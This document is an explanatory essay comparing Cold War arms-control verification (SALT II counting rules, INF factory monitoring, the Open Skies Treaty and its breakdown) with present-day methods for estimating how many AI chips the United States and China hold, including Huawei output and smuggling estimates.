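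SALT II, signed in June 1979, dealt with multiple warheads through counting rules. If a state had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Launchers that looked like those for multiple-warhead missiles also counted as such. At two missile fields in Ukraine, where silos for single-warhead missiles resembled silos for multiple-warhead ones, the Soviet Union agreed to count them all in the more heavily restricted category. These rules sometimes overstated what a state had, but they made it possible to count by satellite even though satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

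During the first round of SALT, the negotiators used American figures for both sides because Soviet delegates would not supply their own. The 1972 agreement gave no total for Soviet ICBM launchers, and the usual figure of 1,618 was an American estimate. *Cold Dawn* (1973), John Newhouse's history of the talks, describes Soviet general Nikolai Ogarkov taking an American delegate aside. Ogarkov asked him not to reveal what he knew about Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on the Soviet delegation, some of whom knew less about the Soviet arsenal than the Americans did.

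Relying on one side's figures had a practical weakness. If the two governments later disagreed about a total, they would have no common starting point from which to count additions and removals. For SALT II the United States insisted on an agreed data base, and the Soviet Union eventually supplied its own numbers. These are the main entries for 18 June 1979:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
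| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov reportedly told his American counterpart that the disclosure had repealed four hundred years of Russian history. Moscow had never before given an adversary such figures, but keeping them secret had already lost most of its military value because the United States had counted the silos by satellite. The Senate never approved SALT II, though both governments said they would respect its main limits.

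### What satellites could not count

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 covered missiles that were much harder to monitor from space. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The most important Soviet missile was the SS-20, which traveled on a large truck. Coe and Vaynman point out that such missiles could move at night and avoid detection by satellites.

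Counting launchers would not have been enough either, because a truck can be reloaded more easily than a silo. Spare missiles can also be stored in any large shed, just as AI chips can be stored in an ordinary warehouse. When the two sides exchanged data for the treaty, Moscow declared 650 SS-20s, of which only 405 were deployed. Some American estimates of the total had been hundreds higher. After more than 25 years of satellite photography, American agencies still disagreed about how many of these missiles were in storage.

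In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, American negotiators proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" at missile-related sites. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would learn about weapons the treaty did not cover. The proposal also risked exposing secrets about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial processes in American factories. Coe and Vaynman report that American policymakers eventually concluded they could not accept their own proposal, and that the CIA recommended having no inspections.

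The final treaty narrowed inspection to sites the two governments had declared. Inspectors could check the initial data, watch the destruction of missiles and make a limited number of short-notice visits each year. They had no right to search an undeclared building, so a government might have hidden a few missiles. But missiles need crews, training, maintenance and flight tests, and under a complete ban a single sighting anywhere would prove a violation. Under a ceiling, inspectors would also have had to show that the total number of missiles exceeded the limit.

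New production was the hardest problem. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages, and an SS-20 could have left the plant inside an SS-25's canister. The negotiators put American inspectors outside the factory, where they watched the exits around the clock and measured any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. An X-ray machine at the gate imaged part of each canister. The image showed the size of the second stage, which was enough to identify the missile without revealing how it was built. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah.

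The machine at the gate provided evidence of compliance without most of the collateral information. The aerial photographs proposed in 1955 could not have separated the two. The Soviets and Americans still argued over how the new machine should operate, and during that dispute, in March 1990, the Soviets moved several missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them. The two sides settled the dispute, and monitoring continued until 2001.

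### Gorbachev and the factory gate

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and his government began accepting inspectors before the factory arrangement existed. In January 1986 he publicly endorsed on-site inspection as part of a plan for nuclear disarmament. That summer he let American seismologists from a private environmental group set up instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site. In September his diplomats signed an agreement in Stockholm that let other countries inspect military exercises in the European part of the Soviet Union and gave the Soviet government no right to refuse.

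Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to Soviet leaders coming to see inspection as less dangerous, even though the actual danger had not fallen much. Drawing on memoirs and records of the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Communist Party, they argue that these leaders decided their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders concluded that inspectors might embarrass the military but would not do much to shift the balance of power.

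This explanation may fit the theory too easily. If a refusal shows that leaders saw a severe trade-off and an acceptance shows that they saw a mild one, the trade-off can explain any outcome. The Politburo records help because they provide evidence of what leaders believed that doesn't depend on what they did. But Gorbachev had other reasons to want a treaty. He needed to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West, and the American missiles that had arrived in Europe in 1983 could reach Soviet territory in minutes. The first round of talks had collapsed over the deployment of those missiles, not over inspection.

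The order of events in 1987 also suggests that politics mattered more than technology on the Soviet side. In February Gorbachev stopped making the treaty conditional on limits to American missile defense. By the summer his negotiators were willing to accept very broad inspections. In July he agreed to give up the missiles in Asia as well as those in Europe, so the treaty could be a worldwide ban, which was easier to verify. In August the Americans retreated to narrower inspections.

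The narrower inspections and the sensor at the factory gate therefore solved an American problem at least as much as a Soviet one. Without them, the United States might have had to choose between exposing its own factories and trusting the Soviet Union not to build new missiles. But the sensor would have been of little use in 1983, because the Soviet leadership would not have let Americans live outside the gate.

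## How the 1992 Open Skies Treaty worked and broke down

President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's plan on 12 May 1989, in a speech at Texas A&M University. Both superpowers had satellites by then, so neither needed the flights as badly as the United States had in 1955. The treaty that followed gave more than thirty states the right to photograph one another from the air. Flights began in 2002. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left in 2021. In the treaty's last years, American critics complained that equal access was helping Russia more, much as Moscow's position in the 1950s had implied that it would help the United States more.

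### Why Bush revived the idea

Bush wanted to test whether Mikhail Gorbachev was serious about glasnost, his policy of openness. He told the graduates that Soviet willingness to accept the flights would "reveal their commitment to change". The Quantico panel had likewise recommended aerial inspection as a test of Moscow. Dunay and Spitzer (2004), in *Open Skies*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, say that a Soviet leader who preached glasnost could hardly find grounds to refuse.

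American officials first thought of the flights as an exchange between the two superpowers. Canada's prime minister, Brian Mulroney, urged Bush to include both sides' allies, and Bush proposed that all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact take part. Jones writes that Bush also hoped to let smaller nations monitor events for themselves, since most had no satellites and depended on what Washington or Moscow chose to tell them.

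The speech contained few details, and Bush had not briefed his allies beforehand. American officials had to decide how many Soviet-bloc planes they could tolerate over the United States. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies estimated that one flight a week, with enough notice, would not endanger secret programs. The United States wanted the two alliances to exchange flights as blocs, but France wanted each state to take part on its own, because some of Moscow's allies might be more eager than Western Europeans to fly over the Soviet Union.

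### Why the talks of 1990 stalled

Foreign ministers from 23 countries met in Ottawa in February 1990. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, generally supported the plan, but his delegation disagreed with NATO on almost every practical question:

| Issue | NATO's position | Soviet position | Treaty of 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Many types, able to work at night and through cloud | A few types, with less detail | Four types, each with a fixed limit on detail |
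| Aircraft | The observing state brings its own | The host supplies it | The host may supply it |
| Territory | No closed areas | Areas closed for national security | Everything open |
| Photographs | Reluctance to share raw data with everyone | Equal access for all | Any party can buy copies |
| Number of flights | More over larger countries | Equal numbers | 42 a year each over the United States and the Russia-Belarus group |

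The Soviet delegates would accept only optical cameras and a radar too coarse to distinguish objects less than about 10 meters apart. Western officials said in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Objections Cloud Optimism for Early Accord on ‘Open Skies’* that Moscow wanted cruder sensors to deny NATO the advantage of its better technology. The list of sensors these officials presented in Budapest that spring included devices for sampling the air and measuring magnetism and gravity. If each side had been free to use its best equipment, the West would have learned more than the Soviets from the same number of flights.

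The Soviet deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, also insisted on sharing the results. "If information is not shared equally you cannot build confidence," he said. The Soviet Union had a practical reason to want this. Its allies were leaving its control, so it could no longer count on them to pass on their photographs.

The dispute over aircraft went back to the Stockholm agreement of 1986 on inspecting military exercises. Soviet negotiators at Stockholm warned that a foreign plane could carry hidden equipment and photograph installations unrelated to the exercise. The delegates agreed that the inspecting and inspected states would choose an aircraft together, but did not settle what would happen if the two states could not agree.

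In 1990, Soviet delegates wanted to close some areas to flights for national security reasons, but not even their allies supported this. They also wanted planes to stay above 10,000 meters over nuclear power stations, chemical plants and crowded cities. Moscow repeated Bulganin's 1955 demand that the flights cover American bases in other countries, such as the Philippines. Washington could not promise access to countries that were not taking part, and Moscow eventually dropped the demand.

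NATO proposed basing the number of flights on a country's size. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Back Bush Idea of Unarmed Air Surveillance* (1990), this would have meant two or three flights a week over the Soviet Union and about one over the United States. Shevardnadze said the plan would work only if all countries were allowed the same number of flights.

The delegates tried again in Budapest from 23 April to 10 May. Their foreign ministers had set aside the next two days for a signing ceremony, which never took place. The Soviet Union accepted radar in principle but did not agree on how sharp its images could be. The talks also showed that nearly every delegation, including those of Moscow's allies, mainly wanted to fly over the Soviet Union.

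### What had changed by March 1992

Later in 1990, at a meeting in Irkutsk, Secretary of State James Baker and Shevardnadze agreed that the Soviet Union would open its whole territory and, in return, any host could insist on supplying the aircraft. In principle, this removed the two largest obstacles, but the conference did not resume for another year.

Meanwhile, NATO governments found a new use for the flights. In November 1990 the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons west of the Urals. The Soviet Union had already moved about 57,000 such weapons east of the mountains, where the treaty's inspectors could not go. Moscow later agreed to report where they were, but only a state with satellites could check the reports. Open Skies flights would also reach the land east of the Urals.

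The Soviet military also had something to gain. Dunay and Spitzer report that Soviet strategists considered it very important to fly over the United States, and Open Skies was the only agreement that would let them. In return for opening Siberia and the Far East to NATO flights, the Soviet Union would be able to fly over the United States and Canada.

The failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 ended the deadlock. When delegates met in Vienna the next month, the Soviet team had no new instructions but acted as if it expected permission to compromise soon. The Warsaw Pact had already dissolved, and the Soviet Union followed in December. Russia took its place in the talks, and the foreign ministers signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992.

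The compromises on sensors and aircraft made the treaty easier for Moscow to accept, but politics did more to bring it about. Baker and Shevardnadze had settled the aircraft question well before the coup, but the Soviet delegation began to settle the other issues only after the coup.

### How the rules dealt with each inequality

The negotiators answered the West's lead in technology by limiting what anyone could use. The text, published as the Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), allows four types of sensor, and every type has to be commercially available to all parties:

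| Sensor | Finest detail allowed | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras | 30 centimeters | Telling a tank from a truck in daylight |
| Video cameras | 30 centimeters | Viewing the ground as the plane passes |
| Infrared scanner | 50 centimeters | Finding warm engines and machinery, including at night |
| Radar | 3 meters | Seeing through cloud and darkness, but too coarse to pick out single vehicles reliably |

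In practice, the cameras were less sharp than the treaty's wording suggests. The treaty defines resolution as the smallest distance at which two objects still look separate. After the signing, the commission that ran the treaty adopted another definition, under which a "30-centimeter" camera could separate two objects only if they were at least about 60 centimeters apart. Analysts could still recognize types of vehicle, which was enough to follow an army's movements.

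The limit on detail also reduced collateral information. A country could learn that a base had forty tanks without learning much about how the tanks were built. Ground staff outside the plane had to remove the sensor covers, so the crew could not take pictures on the way to or from the host country. The treaty also banned crews from transmitting images during a flight, so nobody could use the images to aim an immediate attack.

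The host's right to supply the aircraft, known as the taxi option, addressed a different effect of the same technological gap. A state with advanced electronics could more easily hide a forbidden sensor in its plane, which a less advanced host might fail to find. Dunay and Spitzer consider the taxi option decisive in winning over the Soviet military. But a host could supply a plane with poor cameras, so the United States and others insisted that a host's plane carry every permitted sensor at the treaty's full resolution.

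Because the treaty opened each member's whole territory, the more secretive state could not keep its advantage by closing the areas that mattered most. Both governments had tried to close such areas with the zones they proposed in 1957. A host could ask for changes to a route for safety reasons, but those changes could not keep observers from seeing any part of the country. According to the history by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, a host could not stop a flight on national security grounds, even over the White House. The only fixed exception to full access was a strip 10 kilometers wide along borders with states outside the treaty.

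Any party to the treaty could read the report of any mission and order copies of the photographs at cost. Moscow had asked for this rule to avoid being the only country that everyone else examined, but it helped states that could afford few flights or none, such as Portugal or Denmark, at least as much.

None of these rules changed how much each state had left to reveal. Satellites, however, had already shown the United States and Russia much of what they could learn about each other from the flights. *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty* (Woolf, 2019) reports that officials and experts at Senate hearings in September 1992 broadly agreed that neither country would learn much new.

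### Quotas and distances

Each state had to accept a certain number of flights a year, called its passive quota. Its active quota, the number it could make over others, could not be larger. No state could use more than half of its active quota over a single country, so the United States could make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus, which the treaty counted as one. The signatories also agreed on a smaller first distribution of flights, based on what each had asked for:

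| | Flights it must accept each year | First distribution: received | First distribution: made | Maximum length of one flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 28 | 26 | 5,000 to 6,500 km |
| United States | 42 | 4 | 9, one of them shared | 3,000 to 4,900 km |
| Germany | 12 | 5 | 4 | 1,200 km |
| Norway | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1,700 km |

The maximum length of a flight depended on the airfield where it began, and the parties later revised some of the distances. Only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States, while eleven parties wanted to fly over Russia and Belarus. Each side had to accept 42 flights, but Russia could expect to be photographed seven times as often as the United States.

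### One flight, from notice to photographs

If Norway wanted to photograph bases in northwestern Russia, it had to notify Russia and all the other parties at least 72 hours before its team arrived. Russia had 24 hours to acknowledge the notice and say whether it would supply the plane. If Russia chose not to supply one, Norway could bring its own or use one that another party had certified.

The team landed at an airfield that Russia had designated and had 96 hours to finish its work. Russian inspectors checked the plane and its sensors. At least 24 hours before takeoff, the Norwegians handed over a mission plan showing the route and altitude. Russia had four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. If the two sides still disagreed eight hours after Norway submitted the plan, Norway could cancel without using up one of its flights.

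Russian monitors flew with the Norwegians to check that they kept to the plan. The plane had priority over ordinary air traffic, but it had to fly directly between the agreed points. It could not circle over one place or cross its own path more than once at the same point. After landing, the two teams sealed the film together. Technicians could develop it in Russia within three days or in Norway within ten days of the team's departure, with officials from the other country watching. Russia received a full copy. Norway had to send every party a report of the mission within seven days of leaving Russia.

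Photographs could therefore reach Norwegian analysts more than two weeks after the first notice. This made the flights better suited to following a military buildup over several weeks than to warning of an attack within days. After seeing the route, the host also had at least a day to move vehicles under cover. According to a 1996 introduction to the treaty by the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon had an automated system to warn American military sites and contractors of approaching flights so that they could use this time to put sensitive equipment indoors.

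### The flight record

The treaty did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. Twenty-two states had ratified it by the middle of 1995, but it also needed Ukraine and Russia, which ratified in 2000 and 2001. Russia's delay was mainly due to a feud between President Boris Yeltsin and parliament, and to officers who remembered American spy flights. Meanwhile, the signatories made more than 350 trial flights. One over Frankfurt closed the airport to other planes for an hour and a half.

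The parties made 67 flights in the first year of regular operation and 74 in 2004. The total had reached 1,426 by December 2018, according to *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019). The United States and its allies had made more than 500 of these flights over Russia. The United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. Russia made many of its flights over Europe, including 20 of the first 24 quota flights over Britain.

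The photographs mattered most in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine. In early 2014, when Russia seized Crimea, the United States and its allies used more than ten flights over Ukraine and Russia to photograph Russian forces. A state could also invite observers to fly over its own territory at short notice, outside the quotas. Ukraine did this in 2014 so that observers could fly along its border and look at Russian troops on the other side. It invited observers again on 6 December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait.

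American satellites could take sharper pictures of the same troops, but the United States was reluctant to release those pictures because they might reveal what the satellites could do. It could show Open Skies photographs to any European government immediately. Russian officials could less easily call these photographs forgeries, because Russia had monitors on flights over its own territory and could get copies of the photographs from all other flights. BITS (2018), a research group in Berlin, points out that the planes could also fly under cloud and choose their routes more freely than satellites can.

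The flights did not deter Russia in 2014, but the pictures helped governments agree on what Russia was doing. The Pentagon described the 2018 flight mainly as a way to reaffirm the U.S. commitment to Ukraine.

### Kaliningrad and the Georgian border

Kaliningrad is a heavily armed Russian region on the Baltic, cut off from the rest of the country by Lithuania and Poland. In 2014 a Polish flight zigzagged over it for so long that it disrupted civilian air traffic. Russia then limited flights there to 500 kilometers, although the treaty allowed up to 5,500. The region is only about 200 kilometers from end to end, so a plane could still cross it twice, though observers could see it less thoroughly than before. The United States objected mainly because Russia had changed the limit on its own, even though the treaty's commission had ruled that no state could shorten the permitted distance.

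The dispute over Georgia began with the rule that kept planes 10 kilometers from the borders of nonmembers. Georgia belonged to the treaty, so planes should have been able to fly up to its border. But since its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia had treated two Georgian regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent countries. They had not signed the treaty, so Russia applied the rule to their borders. Most other parties could not accept this without appearing to recognize the two regions. Georgia responded by refusing Russian flights over its territory, and Russia offered to lift its ban if Georgia let them resume. Because of this dispute, the parties did not agree on quotas for 2018 and made no regular flights that year.

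Other countries also restricted flights. Turkey kept a Russian plane away from its border with Syria in 2016. The United States answered the Kaliningrad limit by shortening Russian flights over Hawaii and stopping Russian crews from staying at two air force bases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the commission resolved some of the American complaints, including an earlier dispute over minimum altitudes above Chechnya that had ended by 2017. But the commission worked by consensus, so it could not overrule Russia on Kaliningrad or Georgia. In September 2019 Russia also turned away an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, the kind of activity the treaty was supposed to let others watch.

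### The complaint changes sides

Some American officials thought the treaty would not have served American interests even if Russia had obeyed it. In 2016 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Russia could gain an advantage by processing digital photographs from the flights. Others in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies warned that the flights helped Russia make up for its weaker satellites. Senator Tom Cotton wanted the United States to withdraw and spend the treaty's funding on combat power.

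This was the inequality of 1955 with the two countries' positions reversed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each country had 100 important facts to find, and that American satellites had already found 95 of Russia's while Russian satellites had found 80 of America's. If the flights raised both totals to 96, Russia would learn 16 facts and the United States only one.

Russian officials had expected an advantage of this kind. In 2001 a note prepared for the Duma, the lower house of parliament, called the treaty a cheap way to offset some of the West's superiority in gathering information. It estimated that the flights would add 6 to 7 percent to the information Russia gathered. Dunay and Spitzer explain that Russian satellites could not match the detail of the treaty's cameras. The note was meant to win votes for ratification, so it may have exaggerated the benefit, but it supports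 the American critics' basic point.

The critics had a weaker case against Russia's new cameras. In the early 1990s Russia objected to digital sensors because the West was ahead in making them. In 2014 it became the first party to use digital cameras on the flights, while the United States was still using film in planes built in the 1960s. Russia's new cameras had to meet the same limit on detail as the old ones, and American inspectors certified that they did. The United States could have closed the gap by modernizing its own planes, which were so unreliable that in 2017 it completed only 64 percent of its scheduled flights over Russia.

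Bell and Wier find it inconsistent to dismiss the flights because commercial satellites are good enough while also fearing what Russia might learn from the flights. The treaty's supporters had a similar difficulty, because their argument that planes could photograph things satellites missed applied to Russian flights over the United States as well as American flights over Russia.

The better reply was that the treaty had always involved more than two countries. In the example, an ally without satellites that began by knowing 40 of Russia's facts would learn 56. John Hawes, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1992 that the flights would greatly improve what most of the other parties knew, and that the United States would be "a major indirect beneficiary" because Europe would be more secure. But Woolf notes that some senators at the time were less worried about Russia, which already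 had satellites, than about the states that would now see American bases for the first time.

Critics answered that the allies could buy commercial images or rely on American intelligence. Woolf reports that supporters objected that Washington was unlikely to share its most secret pictures, and that allies could not be sure a commercial one was unaltered. Many Europeans also remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war and wanted to judge for themselves. Germany took delivery of a new Open Skies plane in 2019, which suggests that its government did not consider satellites an adequate substitute.

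The critics were probably right that Russia learned more from each flight over the United States than the United States learned from each flight over Russia. But leaving would not necessarily improve the American position, because if Russia left too, American allies would lose photographs they valued. The treaty's value to Washington depended on how much Washington cared about its allies' ability to take their own photographs.

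### The withdrawals

On 21 May 2020 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, citing Russian violations. European allies had defended the treaty, and Ukraine had warned that an American exit could lead Russia to restrict or ban flights. The United States promised to share some of its own intelligence to make up for the loss. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020, after the six months' notice that the treaty required.

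The American exit created a new inequality for Russia. It could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and might give the United States their photographs. Moscow had demanded the rule on sharing copies in 1990 to protect itself, but sharing had now become a risk. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass the photographs on. It did not get the assurance it wanted, and on 15 January 2021 it announced that it would leave too.

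Joe Biden had become president that month, and Russia waited to complete its exit until it knew whether he would rejoin the treaty. In May his administration told Moscow that he would not. According to another edition of the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty*, American officials had told allies that rejoining while Russia was still breaking the rules could "send the wrong message to Russia". The US Air Force retired its two observation planes in May and June. President Vladimir Putin signed the law on withdrawal on 7 June, and Russia formally left on 18 December 2021. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine two months later, no European state had a right to fly over the Russian bases from which the troops set out.

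In 2026 the treaty is still in force among 32 states, including Canada, Ukraine, Belarus and most of Europe. They can still photograph one another's territory, but not Russia's, which almost all of them joined the treaty to observe.

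## What each side can count of the other's AI chips

Open Skies crews could photograph tanks and bombers because armies keep many of them outdoors. AI chips sit inside data centers, so a government would have to estimate how many its rival has mainly from business records. As in 1955, the United States is more open than its rival. American chip companies report their revenue to investors every quarter, while Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, does not disclose how many it produces. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), cites two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output that differ by about 50 percent. One came from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis and the other from Bloomberg.

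### The sum behind a count

Chip inventory accounting rests on one equation:

**chips held now = chips held at the last count + production + imports − exports − retirements**

Imports include smuggled chips. A mistake in any term stays in the total until the chips involved go out of service, which takes roughly three to six years according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales.

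Because some chips are far more powerful than others, analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak processing speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the main designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly half of them that year. An observer therefore needs more precise counts of recent chips than of older ones.

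Counting the world's AI chips requires only production and retirement figures, but counting one country's chips also requires knowing where each chip went, which is much harder to find out.

### What American records reveal

An analyst in Beijing could estimate Nvidia's output from its published accounts. Nvidia reported $102.3 billion in revenue from AI computing products in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides revenue like this among the chip models on sale, then divides each part by an average price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also announced some totals, which provide a test of the method:

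| Chips sold outside China by October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Huang's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, the H100's generation | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell, the next generation | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Total | 6.84 million | 7 million |

The total is only 2 percent too low because the two errors nearly cancel. The estimate is about 7 percent too low in processing power, since a Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as powerful as a Hopper.

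Other American companies' chips are harder to count. Google doesn't publish how many of its own AI chips it buys, so Epoch AI estimates Google's share of the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture. It then has to guess the price per chip. Analysts' figures for one recent model range from $8,000 to $13,000, and the same spending would buy over 60 percent more chips at the lower price.

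Epoch AI made a larger error with Amazon. In January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips, mostly by studying the data centers that used them. A month later Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. If China had relied on the first estimate to check an agreement, it would have suspected the United States of hiding 1.1 million chips that did not exist. That many chips would have amounted to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, more than Huawei produced in 2025.

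Beijing could check the sales figures against the supply chain, because only a few companies make the essential parts. According to notes to a proposed treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, the processors that do the calculations. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a database of how much advanced logic, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. If a company's claimed sales required far fewer memory stacks than it had bought, an analyst would have a reason to look for unreported chips.

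These sources show how many chips exist much better than they show who has them. Nvidia's revenue would include sales of chips that ended up in a classified government data center, but it would not identify them. Published accounts also leave out the location of many ordinary chips. Even chips with known owners can be miscounted. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its estimates after finding that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". The mistake had raised the world total by 5 percent, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is nearly twice Huawei's output for 2025.

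### Legal imports and smuggling

American officials can count China's legal imports fairly well because American companies sell the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, a weakened Nvidia chip designed to comply with export controls, before Washington restricted their sale in April 2025. Together the chips equaled only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. In January 2026 the United States began considering licenses for the H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the new rule could permit up to one million sales. A license only sets a maximum, so an analyst would still need delivery records.

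Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI estimates them in two ways, starting from opposite ends of the journey.

The first method adds up chips that prosecutors or journalists say official buyers outside China passed on to smugglers or could not account for. These cases come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, and two of them make up nearly 90 percent of that total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, reporters found that a Singaporean cloud company had imported tens of thousands more chips than its data centers appeared to contain. Neither case proves that all the chips reached China. Epoch AI allows for false or exaggerated allegations and assumes that investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips. This gives a central estimate of 530,000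 H100-equivalents.

The second method starts with dealers in China, who can legally sell these chips and advertise them. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 such dealers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, which could be anywhere from a few hundred chips a year to many thousands. It then adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which brings the total to about 700,000 chips.

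Combining the two methods gives an estimate of 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. They agree fairly well, but each depends heavily on a guess about something nobody has observed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, had earlier estimated 452,000, well within Epoch AI's range.

Customs records also give clues about chip smuggling, and in one case China's revealed more than Malaysia's. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

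If an analyst assumes that a chip smuggled into China is still in the country that first bought it, the American-aligned total will be too high and the Chinese total too low. The Chinese government may not have a complete list of smuggled chips, so even an honest declaration from Beijing could leave some out.

### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI's collection of estimates for 2025 shows that the disagreement over Huawei was about which models it made as well as how many:

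| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Bernstein, a brokerage | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| Bloomberg | Not given | About 300,000 | Not given |
| US Commerce Department | Not given | Not given | 200,000 |

The size of the disagreement depends on what is compared. For the 910C alone, the SemiAnalysis figure is more than twice Bloomberg's. SemiAnalysis and Bernstein are only 15 percent apart on the total number of chips, but about 40 percent apart on processing power at Epoch AI's conversion rates, because the 910C is more than twice as powerful as the 910B. Much of that difference would not show up under a treaty that limited the number of chips.

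The estimates also rest on different evidence. Bloomberg's article in Gulf News, *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, relied on people familiar with Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis modeled factory capacity and the share of chips that work. The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China, which would exclude many of Huawei's best. A teardown of the 910C showed processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had evaded export controls in 2024 by buying about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company. Epoch AI prefers the SemiAnalysis figure because SemiAnalysis's model is the most detailed, and puts Huawei's 2025 output at about 800,000 chips, or 530,000 H100-equivalents.

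For 2026, Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million chips by working out how many Huawei could equip with memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that Chinese factories can supply | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

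The entries vary in quality. The first comes from a press report about Huawei's plans. Epoch AI estimated smuggled memory by assuming that excess revenue at two distributors came from illegal sales, a method it calls highly speculative. The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips, which gives it some support, though a company can miss its own target.

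Measured in processing power, Huawei's output for 2026 would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Huawei would make no more than 6 percent as much as Nvidia. Washington can therefore be confident that Huawei is far behind without knowing its exact output. IFP similarly expected China as a whole to produce 1 to 4 percent as much as the United States in 2025. But the top of that range is four times the bottom, which would be a serious problem for a treaty that set an exact limit.

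Memory is a better guide to output than processor factories are. SemiAnalysis calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei's main supplier, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. An analyst who counted only those factories would greatly overestimate Huawei's output. But memory may become harder to track. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026 and Chinese HBM production to grow rapidly through 2028. As Huawei buys less abroad, foreign suppliers' records will reveal less about its production.

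Some Chinese chip figures are public too. Cambricon, a smaller chip designer listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, reported that it produced 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436. Excluding small chips meant for other uses, Epoch AI counts about 110,000 AI chips sold, or around 29,000 H100-equivalents. So outsiders have a better count for Cambricon than for Google. But several other Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, are increasing production of their own chips, and Epoch AI's sales database doesn't yet include them.

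Satellites can help check these numbers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, cooling equipment and company statements. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* marks a building as operating when colored streaks in the images show that its cooling fans are turning. Cooling roughly indicates how much electricity the chips use, but analysts need to know the chip model to work out how many there are. Cold War satellites had a similar limit, because they could not show how many warheads a missile carried.

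Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on verified Chinese computing systems as a lower bound, citing "broader opacity" about the country's infrastructure. They left China out of their chart of planned data centers.

### Computing rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips outside China by renting computing power from foreign data centers, which American rules generally allow with some restrictions on users and purposes. Those chips should be counted in the country where they are located. If China destroyed some of its own chips, its companies could keep renting until the foreign owners cut them off.

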